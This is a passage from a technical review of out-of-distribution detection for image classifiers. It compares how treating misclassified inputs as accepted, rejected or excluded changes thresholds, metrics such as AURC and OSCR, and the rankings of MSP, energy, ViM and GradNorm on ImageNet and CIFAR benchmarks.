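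The last case is a labeling mistake in the test set. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a Ragdoll "Ragdoll", but the dataset lists it as a Birman. The conventional test is unaffected because it doesn't use breed labels. A test that leaves errors out loses one valid picture. A test that rejects errors penalizes the detector for accepting the photo, although the prediction is right and the photo is within the classifier's scope. If a tenth of the recorded errors were of this kind and all scored high, a detector that caught every real error would still appear to accept 10% of the recorded errors.

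### Measuring each treatment

Suppose a test set has 100 pets and 50 cars, and the classifier labels 80 of the pets correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the detector gives only four different scores.

| Score | Correct pets | Misclassified pets | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

A threshold of 3 accepts 95 of the 100 pets, as the all-ID criterion requires. A threshold of 5 accepts 76 of the 80 correctly classified pets, as the correct-only criterion requires. Averly and Chao report two FPRs at the correct-only threshold, one for OOD inputs (5 of 50 cars, or 10%) and one for misclassified inputs (10 of 20 pets, or 50%). Pooling the two groups would give 21%, but that figure depends on how many cars are in the test set.

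For covariate-shifted inputs, they keep the same threshold and calculate an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the share of correctly labelled inputs that the detector accepts.

Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field that classifies inputs from known classes and rejects the rest, uses the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. According to *OpenAUC* (2022), the curve is an adaptation of one from face recognition. It plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the FPR on OOD inputs as the threshold varies. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), the CCR is the share of all ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts. With $A$ for accuracy and $a_+$ for the share of correct ID inputs accepted, as before,

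$$\text{CCR} = A\,a_+.$$

A misclassified input can't add to the CCR, whether the detector accepts it or not. The OSCR curve is therefore the ROC curve for correct predictions against OOD inputs, with its height multiplied by the accuracy $A$. The area under it is $A \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$, the first term in the weighted average for the usual AUROC. In the example, the area is 0.80 × 0.967, or 0.774.

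The area can never exceed the accuracy, as *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) also notes, so a method with a better classifier can get a larger area even if its detector is worse. *GHOST* (2025) objects that the area combines all possible thresholds while a real system uses only one, so it also reports the FPR at the point where the CCR is 95% of the accuracy. In the example, the CCR at that point is 76% and the FPR is 10%. Since the CCR is $A\,a_+$, this FPR always equals Averly and Chao's FPR on OOD inputs, which comes from a different field. *SmoothOperator* (2026) instead fixes the FPR at 5% and reports the CCR.

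Selective classification uses two quantities that count everything the detector accepts:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted inputs}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted failures}}{\text{accepted inputs}}.$$

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and a lower AURC is better. The next table gives the results for the example, including risk and AURC for all three treatments, although conventional OOD papers don't normally report these two metrics.

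| Treatment of errors | Threshold | Cars accepted | Errors accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 3 | 20% | 80%, as successes | 105 of 150 | 9.5% | 0.084 |
| Reject | 5 | 10% | 50%, as failures | 91 of 150 | 16.5% | 0.181 |
| Leave out | 5 | 10% | not counted | 81 of 130 | 6.2% | 0.097 |

The last two rows describe the same detector and the same decisions. The risk is 16.5% in one and 6.2% in the other because only the first treats ten accepted pets as errors. The all-ID threshold accepts more errors and more cars, yet its risk looks lower than 16.5% because the errors are counted as successes. A risk or an AURC therefore means little unless the reader knows how the paper treated errors.

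Risk also depends on the mix of inputs. With 500 cars instead of 50 and the same spread of scores, the second row's risk would rise from 16.5% to 44%, while both FPRs would stay the same. Xia and Bouganis stress that users can choose the relative cost $\beta$ but will know little about how common OOD inputs will be. Their version of selective risk uses the total cost of failures instead of the number of failures. At $\beta = 0.2$, an accepted car costs four times as much as an accepted error, and the average cost in the second row is (10 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8)/91, or 0.066.

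Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure because it evaluates the classifier as well as the detector. Some scores require retraining the classifier. If retraining adds errors that are easy to detect, the AUROC for detecting errors rises even though the system has got worse, whereas AURC counts the added errors. A less accurate classifier tends to do worse even in their new-class test, because removing more errors leaves a larger share of OOD inputs.

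The drawback is that much of an AURC may not depend on the detector. If a share $r$ of the test inputs are failures, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. For the second row, where $r$ is 70/150, this accounts for 0.131 of the AURC of 0.181. A variant called excess AURC subtracts this part, but Jaeger and colleagues advise against relying on it because it again ignores the classifier's performance.

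Rounding can distort any of these measures when the score is MSP. Very confident predictions all round to a probability of exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank them. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of a Vision Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 at the standard 32-bit precision. They recommend 64-bit precision for the calculation.

### Setting the threshold before deployment

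Neither criterion needs OOD data to set its threshold. The all-ID criterion needs only unlabelled ID inputs, while the correct-only criterion needs a labelled ID validation set to show which predictions are right.

This fixes how many good inputs the detector rejects, but not how many bad ones it accepts. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that in the all-ID case, ID data is enough to choose a tolerable rate of wrongly rejected ID inputs, but OOD data is needed to weigh that rate against missed OOD inputs. Minimizing selective risk on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs also requires an estimate of how common the OOD inputs are.

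One can also choose the threshold by starting from a tolerable error rate. Jaeger and colleagues tried an existing algorithm that looks for the threshold with the highest coverage while limiting the probability that the risk exceeds a chosen target. They used CIFAR-100, a target risk of 15%, and a score from ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The thresholds kept the risk close to the target on ID test images. As they had expected, the guarantee began to fail on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, because it depends on the inputs in use resembling the validation set.

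A third option is to put the threshold where the scores best separate correct from incorrect predictions on validation data. DeVries and Taylor did this when they used misclassified inputs as stand-ins for OOD inputs, and *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) does the same for a model that predicts the quality of arc welds.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether examples of possible threats would help. They adopted the out-of-model-scope definition and combined three datasets, two networks and four detectors. Each of the 24 combinations faced nine threats, which were three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts and three adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause an error). For every threat they chose a threshold on four different sets of data:

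- ID data alone
- ID data and the threat that the detector would face
- ID data and the other eight threats
- ID data and all nine threats

They chose the threshold in two ways. The first maximized an F1 score for catching wrong predictions, after they had balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions. Without that balancing, F1 had led the detector to reject every test input in 116 of 864 trials. The second maximized the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of wrong predictions rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted.

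Thresholds were best when the coming threat was known. A collection of other threats did not give the same benefit. Judged by g-mean, thresholds that maximized the g-mean on ID data alone did better than thresholds that maximized F1 on ID data plus the other eight threats. Judged by F1, the two did about equally well. Adding the coming threat to the other eight made no detectable difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that a wide variety of threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, so the best threshold for the collection suits no single threat. They advise anyone who doesn't know which threat is coming to use ID data alone and maximize the g-mean.

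They also compared the g-mean threshold with the one that accepts 95% of correct predictions, which is the correct-only threshold when the data is all ID. The g-mean threshold did better on both F1 and g-mean. It rejected more wrong predictions, but also more correct ones. In the pet example, the g-mean on the 100 pets is 0.69 at the correct-only threshold of 5 and 0.77 at a threshold of 7. The higher threshold accepts one car instead of five, but rejects 20 of the 80 correct predictions instead of four. The g-mean gives equal weight to accepting a wrong prediction and rejecting a correct one, and many users would not. But the 95% target is no less arbitrary, and these results give no reason to make it the default when errors are serious.

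Whatever the rule, the validation data has to resemble what the system will see. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on the ID training data to reject 10% of ID inputs. Across 96 combinations of data and features from images, text and documents, the detector rejected an average of 19.4% of ID test inputs. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave the intended 10%. These thresholds were based on all ID inputs, but there is no obvious reason a threshold based only on correctly classified inputs would be safer, since a classifier also makes fewer errors on its training data.

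Adjusting the threshold to the inputs that arrive in use can correct this, but only at a price if nobody labels them. Balachandran proves that a stream of ID inputs that have drifted can look exactly like a stream that contains some OOD inputs. A rule without labels must treat the two alike. If it rejects no more than a share $\alpha$ of the drifted ID inputs, then in the worst case it catches at most

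$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the OOD inputs, where $\pi$ is their share of the stream. With $\alpha$ at 10% and $\pi$ at 5%, the limit is 69%. Labelling a sample of recent inputs would avoid this limit, and a correct-only threshold needs such labels anyway.

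## How the ranking of detection methods changes

The choice of acceptance criterion also affects which score looks best in a benchmark. Averly and Chao measured this effect across six ImageNet classifiers, five scores and eight OOD datasets by changing only the threshold. They set each threshold once under the all-ID criterion and once under the correct-only criterion, and each time measured the share of OOD images that passed. This share doesn't count misclassified ID images that were accepted, so any change in the ranking comes from the OOD images alone.

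Five of the datasets contain pictures of house numbers, textures, scenes (Places and SUN), and plants and animals (iNaturalist). The sixth is ImageNet-O. The last two are the easy and hard parts of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that contains ImageNet. Classes in the easy part are far from ImageNet's (a candle versus a dog, for example), while those in the hard part are close (a wolf versus a dog).

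### Five scores on one network

The table shows results for the standard ResNet-50, averaged over the eight datasets. The last column gives the extra share of ID images that the detector rejects when the threshold moves up.

| Score | OOD accepted, all-ID criterion | OOD accepted, correct-only criterion | Fall, in points | Extra ID images rejected, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.1% | 48.6% | 17.5 | 8.0 |
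| Maximum logit | 61.4% | 46.2% | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Energy | 61.4% | 48.6% | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| ViM | 62.4% | 52.7% | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| GradNorm | 49.0% | 46.2% | 2.8 | 1.3 |

GradNorm performs best under the all-ID criterion, accepting 49% of the OOD images, 12 percentage points fewer than the next-best score, and MSP performs worst. Under the correct-only criterion, maximum logit matches GradNorm, MSP and energy are 2.4 points behind, and ViM is last. The gap between the best and worst scores shrinks from 17 points to 6.5.

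All five scores improve, but by very different amounts. The scores that best separate errors from correct predictions gain the most, as expected from the threshold argument.

The last two columns show that most of the difference in gains comes from how far the thresholds move. Measured in ID images, MSP's threshold moves about six times as far as GradNorm's, and the share of OOD images accepted also falls about six times as much. For each extra point of ID images rejected, that share falls by between 2.2 and 2.7 points, whichever score is used, so MSP's larger gain is not mainly due to OOD images being concentrated just below its correct-only threshold.

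### The hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted under the all-ID criterion, followed by the percentage accepted under the correct-only criterion.

| OOD dataset | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ViM | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 12.9 → 4.2 | 7.5 → 2.3 | 8.2 → 2.9 | 0.8 → 0.2 | 1.1 → 0.9 |
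| Textures | 66.0 → 45.1 | 54.4 → 36.3 | 52.1 → 37.8 | 15.7 → 9.1 | 32.4 → 29.3 |
| Places | 71.6 → 48.8 | 65.7 → 46.2 | 65.4 → 48.9 | 83.5 → 72.4 | 48.7 → 44.8 |
| SUN | 68.6 → 45.4 | 59.9 → 38.8 | 58.3 → 41.2 | 82.1 → 69.7 | 37.3 → 33.8 |
| iNaturalist | 52.8 → 29.6 | 50.9 → 26.8 | 54.0 → 32.5 | 71.8 → 55.5 | 27.0 → 23.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 84.9 → 79.2 | 95.6 → 94.4 |
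| SSB, easy | 72.6 → 50.8 | 69.0 → 50.0 | 69.2 → 53.4 | 76.2 → 63.3 | 69.8 → 66.3 |
| SSB, hard | 84.5 → 65.2 | 83.8 → 69.4 | 83.9 → 72.3 | 83.9 → 72.4 | 80.1 → 76.5 |

On the hard part of the SSB, where unfamiliar classes resemble familiar ones, changing the criterion moves MSP from worst to best and GradNorm from best to worst, while the three scores between them keep their order. For someone concerned mainly with such classes, the best choice of detector for this classifier therefore depends on the criterion.

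The unequal threshold shifts also explain this. Under the all-ID criterion, the five scores lie within 4.5 points of one another. MSP then improves by 19 points and GradNorm by less than 4. On iNaturalist, MSP improves by 23 points, but GradNorm starts 26 points ahead and stays first.

The SSB results deserve some extra weight if the aim is to detect new classes. As Averly and Chao point out, its images share the style of ImageNet's, so a detector can't rely on an unusual look. Once the criterion changes, GradNorm also comes last on the easy part of SSB, more than 15 points behind MSP.

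### What stays the same

The best-performing score on ResNet-50 changes on only one of the eight datasets. ViM leads by a wide margin on textures under both criteria. At the correct-only threshold, it lets through 9.1% of texture images, compared with 29.3% for the runner-up, GradNorm. GradNorm remains first on both scene datasets and on iNaturalist, although its lead on iNaturalist shrinks from 24 points to 3.

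No score is best in every case under either criterion. ViM does very well on textures but is the worst of the five on scenes, where it accepts about 70% of the pictures even at the higher threshold. Averly and Chao also see "no definite winner" and say only that MSP performs about as well as the more advanced methods.

ImageNet-O needs separate treatment because its creators chose the images to fool MSP on a ResNet-50. Leaving it out lowers every average at the correct-only threshold, to 38.5% for maximum logit, 39.3% for GradNorm, 41.3% for both MSP and energy, and 48.9% for ViM. Maximum logit then has a narrow lead, but the pattern is otherwise the same. The bias seems to carry over to other networks, since MSP accepts 85% to 99% of ImageNet-O on the other five classifiers. Some of the images may also not be OOD, since Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet-O includes a class called "pastry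 dough", although ImageNet already has a class for dough.

ViM's good result on textures may not extend to new classes photographed in the usual way, and it doesn't on the hard part of the SSB. Yang and colleagues argue that newer scores respond more to an unfamiliar look than to an unfamiliar class. In one of their examples, they zoomed in on an ImageNet picture of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the picture's ViM and ReAct scores fell sharply relative to those of OOD pictures. (ReAct limits unusually large features before it computes the score.) Rejecting the texture pictures is still correct, because they are OOD whatever the reason a detector rejects them.

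### The other five classifiers

The next table gives the averages over the eight datasets for the other five networks, again with the all-ID result first. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 are smaller and larger versions of ResNet-50.

| Classifier | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ViM | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.6 → 50.2 | 63.6 → 46.7 | 62.3 → 47.6 | 69.9 → 62.1 | 47.9 → 43.0 |
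| ResNet-152 | 65.2 → 48.8 | 57.8 → 42.3 | 57.7 → 43.6 | 57.1 → 45.9 | 52.1 → 50.4 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 71.6 → 57.0 | 75.4 → 63.3 | 88.6 → 88.6 | 54.7 → 50.4 | 99.2 → 99.4 |
| Vision Transformer | 64.8 → 49.5 | 62.5 → 47.6 | 65.4 → 55.7 | 52.1 → 42.9 | 96.4 → 96.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 69.3 → 52.2 | 76.5 → 63.0 | 85.1 → 80.4 | 86.0 → 81.2 | 66.0 → 64.9 |

MSP improves most on all five classifiers, by 15 to 19 points, and GradNorm improves least or gets slightly worse. On ResNet-152, GradNorm falls from first place to last because it hardly changes while the others improve by 11 points or more. On the CLIP network, MSP overtakes GradNorm and ends almost 11 points ahead of the next-best method. GradNorm stays first on ResNet-18, as does ViM on the robust ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer.

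Despite its improvement, MSP moves up by at most one place in the ranking by these averages on any of the six classifiers, because the scores just ahead of it improve nearly as much. The improvement mostly narrows the gap between MSP and the scores ahead of it.

The change is larger when datasets are counted individually. Six classifiers and eight datasets make 48 comparisons, and the best method changes in 16 of them. MSP is best in 6 under the all-ID criterion and in 17 under the correct-only criterion, while GradNorm falls from 17 to 9. ViM is best in 15 and then 14, so its strengths depend little on the criterion. Maximum logit is best in 6 both times, and energy drops from 4 to 2. A few of these changes depend on differences of less than a point, such as MSP's lead over GradNorm on textures with the CLIP network, so the exact counts are not very reliable. The pattern on the SSB is more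 convincing, because MSP is best in 3 of the 12 comparisons on the SSB's two parts under the all-ID criterion and in 9 under the correct-only criterion.

### Errors and OOD inputs measured separately

Averly and Chao's comparison shows how the ranking on OOD inputs changes. Xia and Bouganis measured how well each score separates correct predictions from errors and, separately, from OOD images. They trained five copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, and averaged the results. The networks misclassified 19% of the ID test images.

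Their nine OOD datasets include four they call "close" (classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet-200, two sets of everyday objects, and iNaturalist) and four they call "far" (textures, two sets of medical images, and random noise). The ninth, ImageNet-O, belongs to neither group. In the table, every threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions.

| Score | AUROC, errors | Errors accepted | AUROC, OOD | OOD accepted | Close OOD accepted | Far OOD accepted |
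|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 52.1% | 91.0% | 43.3% | 44.8% | 37.6% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 69.8% | 92.1% | 35.3% | 46.3% | 17.7% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 78.1% | 92.3% | 38.1% | 59.0% | 15.3% |
| GradNorm | 60.2% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 21.9% |

MSP is clearly the best of the four at finding errors. GradNorm does little better than random guessing.

In the conventional test, energy beats MSP. Xia and Bouganis point out that a score can improve its result in this test either by ranking OOD inputs further below correct predictions or by ranking errors closer to correct predictions. Only the first helps a user who wants wrong predictions rejected.

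With iNaturalist as the OOD dataset, energy looks better than MSP at OOD detection mainly because it accepts more misclassified in-distribution inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, energy accepts 31.7% of the iNaturalist pictures and MSP accepts 33.2%, and their AUROCs are within 0.1 points of each other. But energy accepts 70% of the misclassified inputs, while MSP accepts 52%.

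Xia and Bouganis describe this as the main source of improvement for the newer scores in general, but their averages support a weaker conclusion. Energy accepts 8 percentage points fewer OOD images than MSP when both accept the same share of correct predictions. Changes in the scores of misclassified inputs can't produce this gain, because the figure excludes them. However, the whole gain comes from the far datasets, including a set of tissue images of which energy accepts 5% and MSP 30%. On the close datasets, energy is slightly worse than MSP, and ViM and GradNorm are worse by about 14 points.

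A score can get most of this benefit without accepting many more errors. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Accepting inputs with low entropy lets through 38.2% of OOD images and 54.1% of errors. Compared with MSP, this gives nearly two thirds of energy's improvement on OOD images but accepts only 2 percentage points more errors, while energy accepts 18 more. Xia and Bouganis build on this with SIRC, which adds information from the features to a score based on the class probabilities.

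The size of energy's gain also depends on the network. With DenseNet-121, another image classifier trained on the same data, energy accepts 38.9% of OOD images and MSP 40.4%, while ViM does worse than both, at 44.7%. The methods still differ widely on misclassified images, of which MSP accepts 52%, energy 67% and ViM 85%.

### When accepted errors count as well

The rankings so far exclude misclassified inputs. If accepting a misclassified input also counts as a mistake, MSP gains again. This second gain comes from credit for the misclassified inputs it rejects, not from any further change in its threshold.

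Suppose that a system using ResNet-50 receives 1,000 ImageNet pictures and 250 OOD pictures, drawn evenly from Averly and Chao's eight datasets, and uses the correct-only threshold. Every score accepts the same number of correct predictions. MSP also accepts about 147 errors (misclassified ImageNet pictures) and 122 OOD pictures, for a total of 269 wrong predictions. The totals are 285 for maximum logit, about 300 for energy, 320 for ViM and 330 for GradNorm. GradNorm was joint first on OOD pictures alone, but it drops to last because it accepts 214 of the 239 errors.

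This ranking depends on how common OOD inputs are. With 1,000 OOD pictures instead of 250, maximum logit and MSP are nearly tied at 631 and 634 wrong predictions, and GradNorm moves ahead of ViM. MSP leads when there are fewer than about 890 OOD pictures per 1,000 ID pictures.

By the same calculation, energy overtakes MSP for Xia and Bouganis's networks at about 420 OOD pictures per 1,000 ID pictures. That number drops to about 170 if all the OOD pictures come from the far datasets, but if they all come from the close ones, energy never overtakes MSP. If accepting an OOD picture does four times as much harm as accepting a misclassified ID picture, the 420 drops to just over 100.

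Xia and Bouganis tested this by measuring selective risk while they varied, one at a time, the share of ID images in the test data and the relative weight of the two mistakes, accepting a misclassified ID image and accepting an OOD image. MSP did best when misclassified ID images accounted for most of the risk, and the other scores improved relative to it as OOD images became more common or were weighted more heavily. On the close OOD datasets, energy and ViM did worse than MSP at every setting. On the far ones, they did clearly better than MSP once there were enough OOD images.

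Whether MSP is the best detector therefore depends on which mistakes count. On OOD inputs alone, changing the criterion mostly brings MSP level with newer scores and puts it ahead on unfamiliar classes that look like ImageNet's. MSP is the best choice more generally only if accepted errors also count and OOD inputs aren't too common, too harmful when accepted, or too easy to recognize as strange.

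### Newer scores

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Averly and Chao's comparison with newer scores, using the same classifier and both thresholds. Two studies from 2026 include enough information for partial comparisons.

Krumpl and colleagues averaged AUROC over their 56 networks separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs. MSP scored slightly higher than GRAM and KNN on the correctly classified inputs and far lower than both on the misclassified ones. Weighting the two averages by the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76% gives an estimated AUROC over all ID inputs, the usual measure, of about 90% for GRAM, 88% for KNN and 85% for MSP. MSP therefore drops from first to last of the three when misclassified inputs are included, and its 4.5-point deficit to GRAM comes entirely from those inputs.

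This is a rough estimate, because the 56 networks differ in accuracy and a single weight can't represent them all. Krumpl and colleagues also interpret the figures differently. They think a robust detector should separate OOD images from both correct and wrong predictions, because its score would then reflect the change in the data and not just whether the classifier is right. By that standard, MSP's low result on errors is a weakness. It is a problem for a user who wants to know that an input is new, for example to collect examples of new classes, but confusing an error with an OOD input does no harm if the user only wants to avoid wrong predictions.

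Li and colleagues tested many scores on a ResNet-18 trained to 77% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They report the usual all-ID AUROC and an AURC that counts both accepted errors and accepted OOD images as failures. A lower AURC is better.

| Score | Near OOD, all-ID AUROC | Near OOD, AURC | Far OOD, all-ID AUROC | Far OOD, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8% | 0.203 | 79.3% | 0.368 |
| Maximum logit | 81.2% | 0.204 | 80.4% | 0.346 |
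| Energy | 81.1% | 0.206 | 80.6% | 0.346 |
| ReAct | 80.7% | 0.214 | 81.5% | 0.336 |
| KNN | 80.5% | 0.221 | 80.9% | 0.347 |
| ViM | 73.4% | 0.271 | 79.1% | 0.359 |
| GradNorm | 76.0% | 0.322 | 75.1% | 0.519 |

On the near datasets, MSP moves from third to first among these seven scores, but only narrowly. KNN has almost the same AUROC as MSP but ends up well behind it. ViM and GradNorm swap the bottom two places.

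On the far datasets, ReAct is first on both measures, and MSP drops from fifth to sixth. This fits Xia and Bouganis's finding that newer scores have a real advantage on inputs that look very different from the training data. For most of these scores, the far AUROC varies by about a point between training runs, so several of the differences in that column are too small to justify a ranking.

These results can't show how much of the reordering is due to the criterion, because Li and colleagues change both the treatment of errors and the measure between the two columns. AURC gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring inputs, since those inputs are accepted at every level of coverage. A score can drop in the ranking because of this weighting alone. Reporting an AUROC or an FPR for correct predictions against OOD inputs would separate the two effects. This would need no new experiments,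 only the labels that a benchmark already has for its ID images.

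## Whether the new rankings hold for other data and classifiers

All six classifiers in Averly and Chao's comparison used the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. MSP gained the most there because it separates errors from correct predictions better than the other scores do. That advantage could depend on the images, on how the new inputs differ from the training data, or on how the network was trained. Three broader benchmarks offer evidence on this, but none sets both thresholds for the same scores.

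### Catching errors on ordinary images

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts from six ID datasets: camera-trap photos of animals (iWildCam), ImageNet pictures sorted into broad groups (BREEDS), medical images (CAMELYON), CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. On each dataset they trained a convolutional network (the family that includes ResNet) and a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the AURC for ordinary ID test images, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better, and scores can be compared fairly only between the two columns for the same network. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of the training classes.

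| ID dataset | Convolutional, MSP | Convolutional, maximum logit | Transformer, MSP | Transformer, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 188 |
| BREEDS | 8.2 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| House numbers | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

MSP wins or ties every comparison, so its strength at finding errors isn't limited to ImageNet. It also compares fairly well with methods designed to estimate confidence. DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence does slightly better on CIFAR-10 (5.2) but much worse on iWildCam (95.8). ConfidNet also does slightly better on CIFAR-10 (5.3) and much worse on iWildCam (143), although it halves MSP's figure on CAMELYON.

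Monte Carlo dropout, a simple way to improve MSP, runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. With the convolutional network, this lowers the AURC to 52.6 on iWildCam and 67.0 on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet ranks errors better on both CIFAR datasets, but dropout also makes the classifier more accurate and has a lower AURC than ConfidNet on both.

The transformer's MSP would have scored much worse with the usual 32-bit arithmetic, which creates ties by rounding it to exactly 1 once the largest logit is roughly 17 above all the others. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting errors was 85.9% with 32 bits and 94.9% with 64. Its AURC, where lower is better, was 3.48 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. Mahalanobis has an AURC of 1.48, so rounding alone would have ranked it ahead of MSP.

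Rounding hardly affected the convolutional networks, because fewer of their predictions are so extreme. It should also matter little for FPR at 95% TPR, because the ties are among the highest scores and that threshold depends on the lowest-scoring few per cent of correct predictions.

Kim and colleagues also found that methods for detecting OOD inputs tend to be worse than MSP at catching errors. They compared MSP with ten other methods, several of which change how the classifier is trained. One of their benchmarks uses 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and a ResNet-152 as the classifier. Near OOD images come from 200 related ImageNet classes, and far OOD images are photos of food, objects and scenes from other datasets. The next table shows AURC, again multiplied by 1,000, for eight of the methods.

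| Method | Accuracy | Errors, AURC | Near OOD, AUROC | Food, AUROC | Objects and scenes, AUROC | All unknowns, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.1% | 42 | 77.5% | 80.7% | 83.2% | 586 |
| CRL | 81.9% | 37 | 78.4% | 80.9% | 83.7% | 578 |
| Ensemble | 84.3% | 30 | 79.1% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 570 |
| Outlier Exposure | 83.2% | 34 | 79.2% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 576 |
| ODIN | 81.1% | 45 | 77.4% | 78.5% | 83.7% | 590 |
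| OpenMax | 81.3% | 59 | 75.6% | 67.5% | 87.0% | 621 |
| ReAct | 81.1% | 67 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 85.9% | 618 |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 80.8% | 74 | 77.9% | 63.5% | 81.1% | 625 |

The ensemble averages the probabilities of five ordinary networks. CRL trains a network to be more confident on images that it classifies correctly more often during training. Outlier Exposure trains a network to spread its probability evenly on images from outside the ID classes. ODIN is the method of Liang and colleagues. OpenMax adjusts the class probabilities with a statistical model of extreme values. The energy method in the last row first fine-tunes the network on images from outside the ID classes, so it differs from the plain energy score.

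The two methods that catch errors best, the ensemble and Outlier Exposure, still use the highest class probability as their score. ODIN, OpenMax, ReAct and fine-tuned energy, all designed for OOD inputs, catch errors less well than plain MSP. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* describes the same problem with many popular OOD methods and attributes it to lower confidence on correct predictions, which brings that confidence closer to the confidence on errors.

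### New classes, near and far

The results are less favourable to MSP on new classes. The new-class tests in FD-Shifts exclude misclassified ID images, so a score gains nothing by detecting errors. The table shows some of the results, in the same units as before.

| ID dataset and new classes | Convolutional, MSP | Convolutional, maximum logit | Transformer, MSP | Transformer, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
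| iWildCam, held-out animals | 217 | 240 | 267 | 360 |
| House numbers, held-out digits | 132 | 131 | 147 | 124 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 312 | 318 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 270 | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 533 | 544 | 456 | 470 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Jaeger and colleagues call the shifts in the first three rows "semantic" because the new classes appear in the same kind of picture as the old ones. They call the shifts in the last three rows "non-semantic". They conclude that OOD methods do best on non-semantic shifts but lose their advantage on semantic ones, with Mahalanobis on house numbers as the only exception.

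That claim seems a little too strong. Mahalanobis also beats the transformer's MSP when the ID data is CIFAR-100 and the new classes come from CIFAR-10, and it does badly mainly on iWildCam. OOD methods don't win every non-semantic comparison either, since MSP beats both maximum logit and Mahalanobis when the ID data is CIFAR-100 and the new images are house numbers.

Many of the leads are small, but AURC can understate them. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as new classes, the convolutional network's AURC is 429 for MSP and 421 for maximum logit. If the test used all the images in both test sets, even a perfect ranking would score about 382. Maximum logit's AURC is only 2% lower than MSP's, but it therefore closes about a sixth of the gap between MSP and a perfect ranking.

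Kim and colleagues' results for far OOD images depend heavily on the dataset. OpenMax and ReAct are better than MSP on objects and scenes but about 12 points worse on food. For near OOD images, no method improves on MSP by as much as 2 points. These images tend to get slightly higher class probabilities than misclassified ID images, presumably because they closely resemble a known class.

The contrast between near and far is sharper in their other benchmark, which uses 40 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID data and the other 60 as near OOD. On house numbers, which are far OOD, Outlier Exposure has an AUROC of 96.1% and fine-tuned energy 93.9%, compared with 74.9% for MSP. But both are worse than MSP on the near classes, and their AURCs for errors are also worse, at 94 and 162 compared with 75. They also lower the classifier's accuracy, by 1.6 and 5.5 points.

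The ensemble comes first overall in both benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its higher accuracy. A rough check is possible because the best possible AURC depends only on how many predictions are correct. If the overall figure pools all the test images, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 510 with the ordinary ImageNet classifier and 497 with the ensemble. That difference (12 before rounding) accounts for most of the ensemble's lead of 16. In the CIFAR benchmark, the difference between perfect rankings accounts for only about 14 of the ensemble's lead of 41, so the ensemble must also rank inputs better there.

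The overall scores reflect errors less than one might expect, because OOD images make up 78% of the ImageNet test images and 88% of the CIFAR ones. Misclassified ImageNet pictures are only about 4% of the ImageNet test images. ReAct's poor overall result therefore can't be due to errors alone, and its weakness on food and near classes must also contribute.

### Why a perfect OOD detector isn't enough

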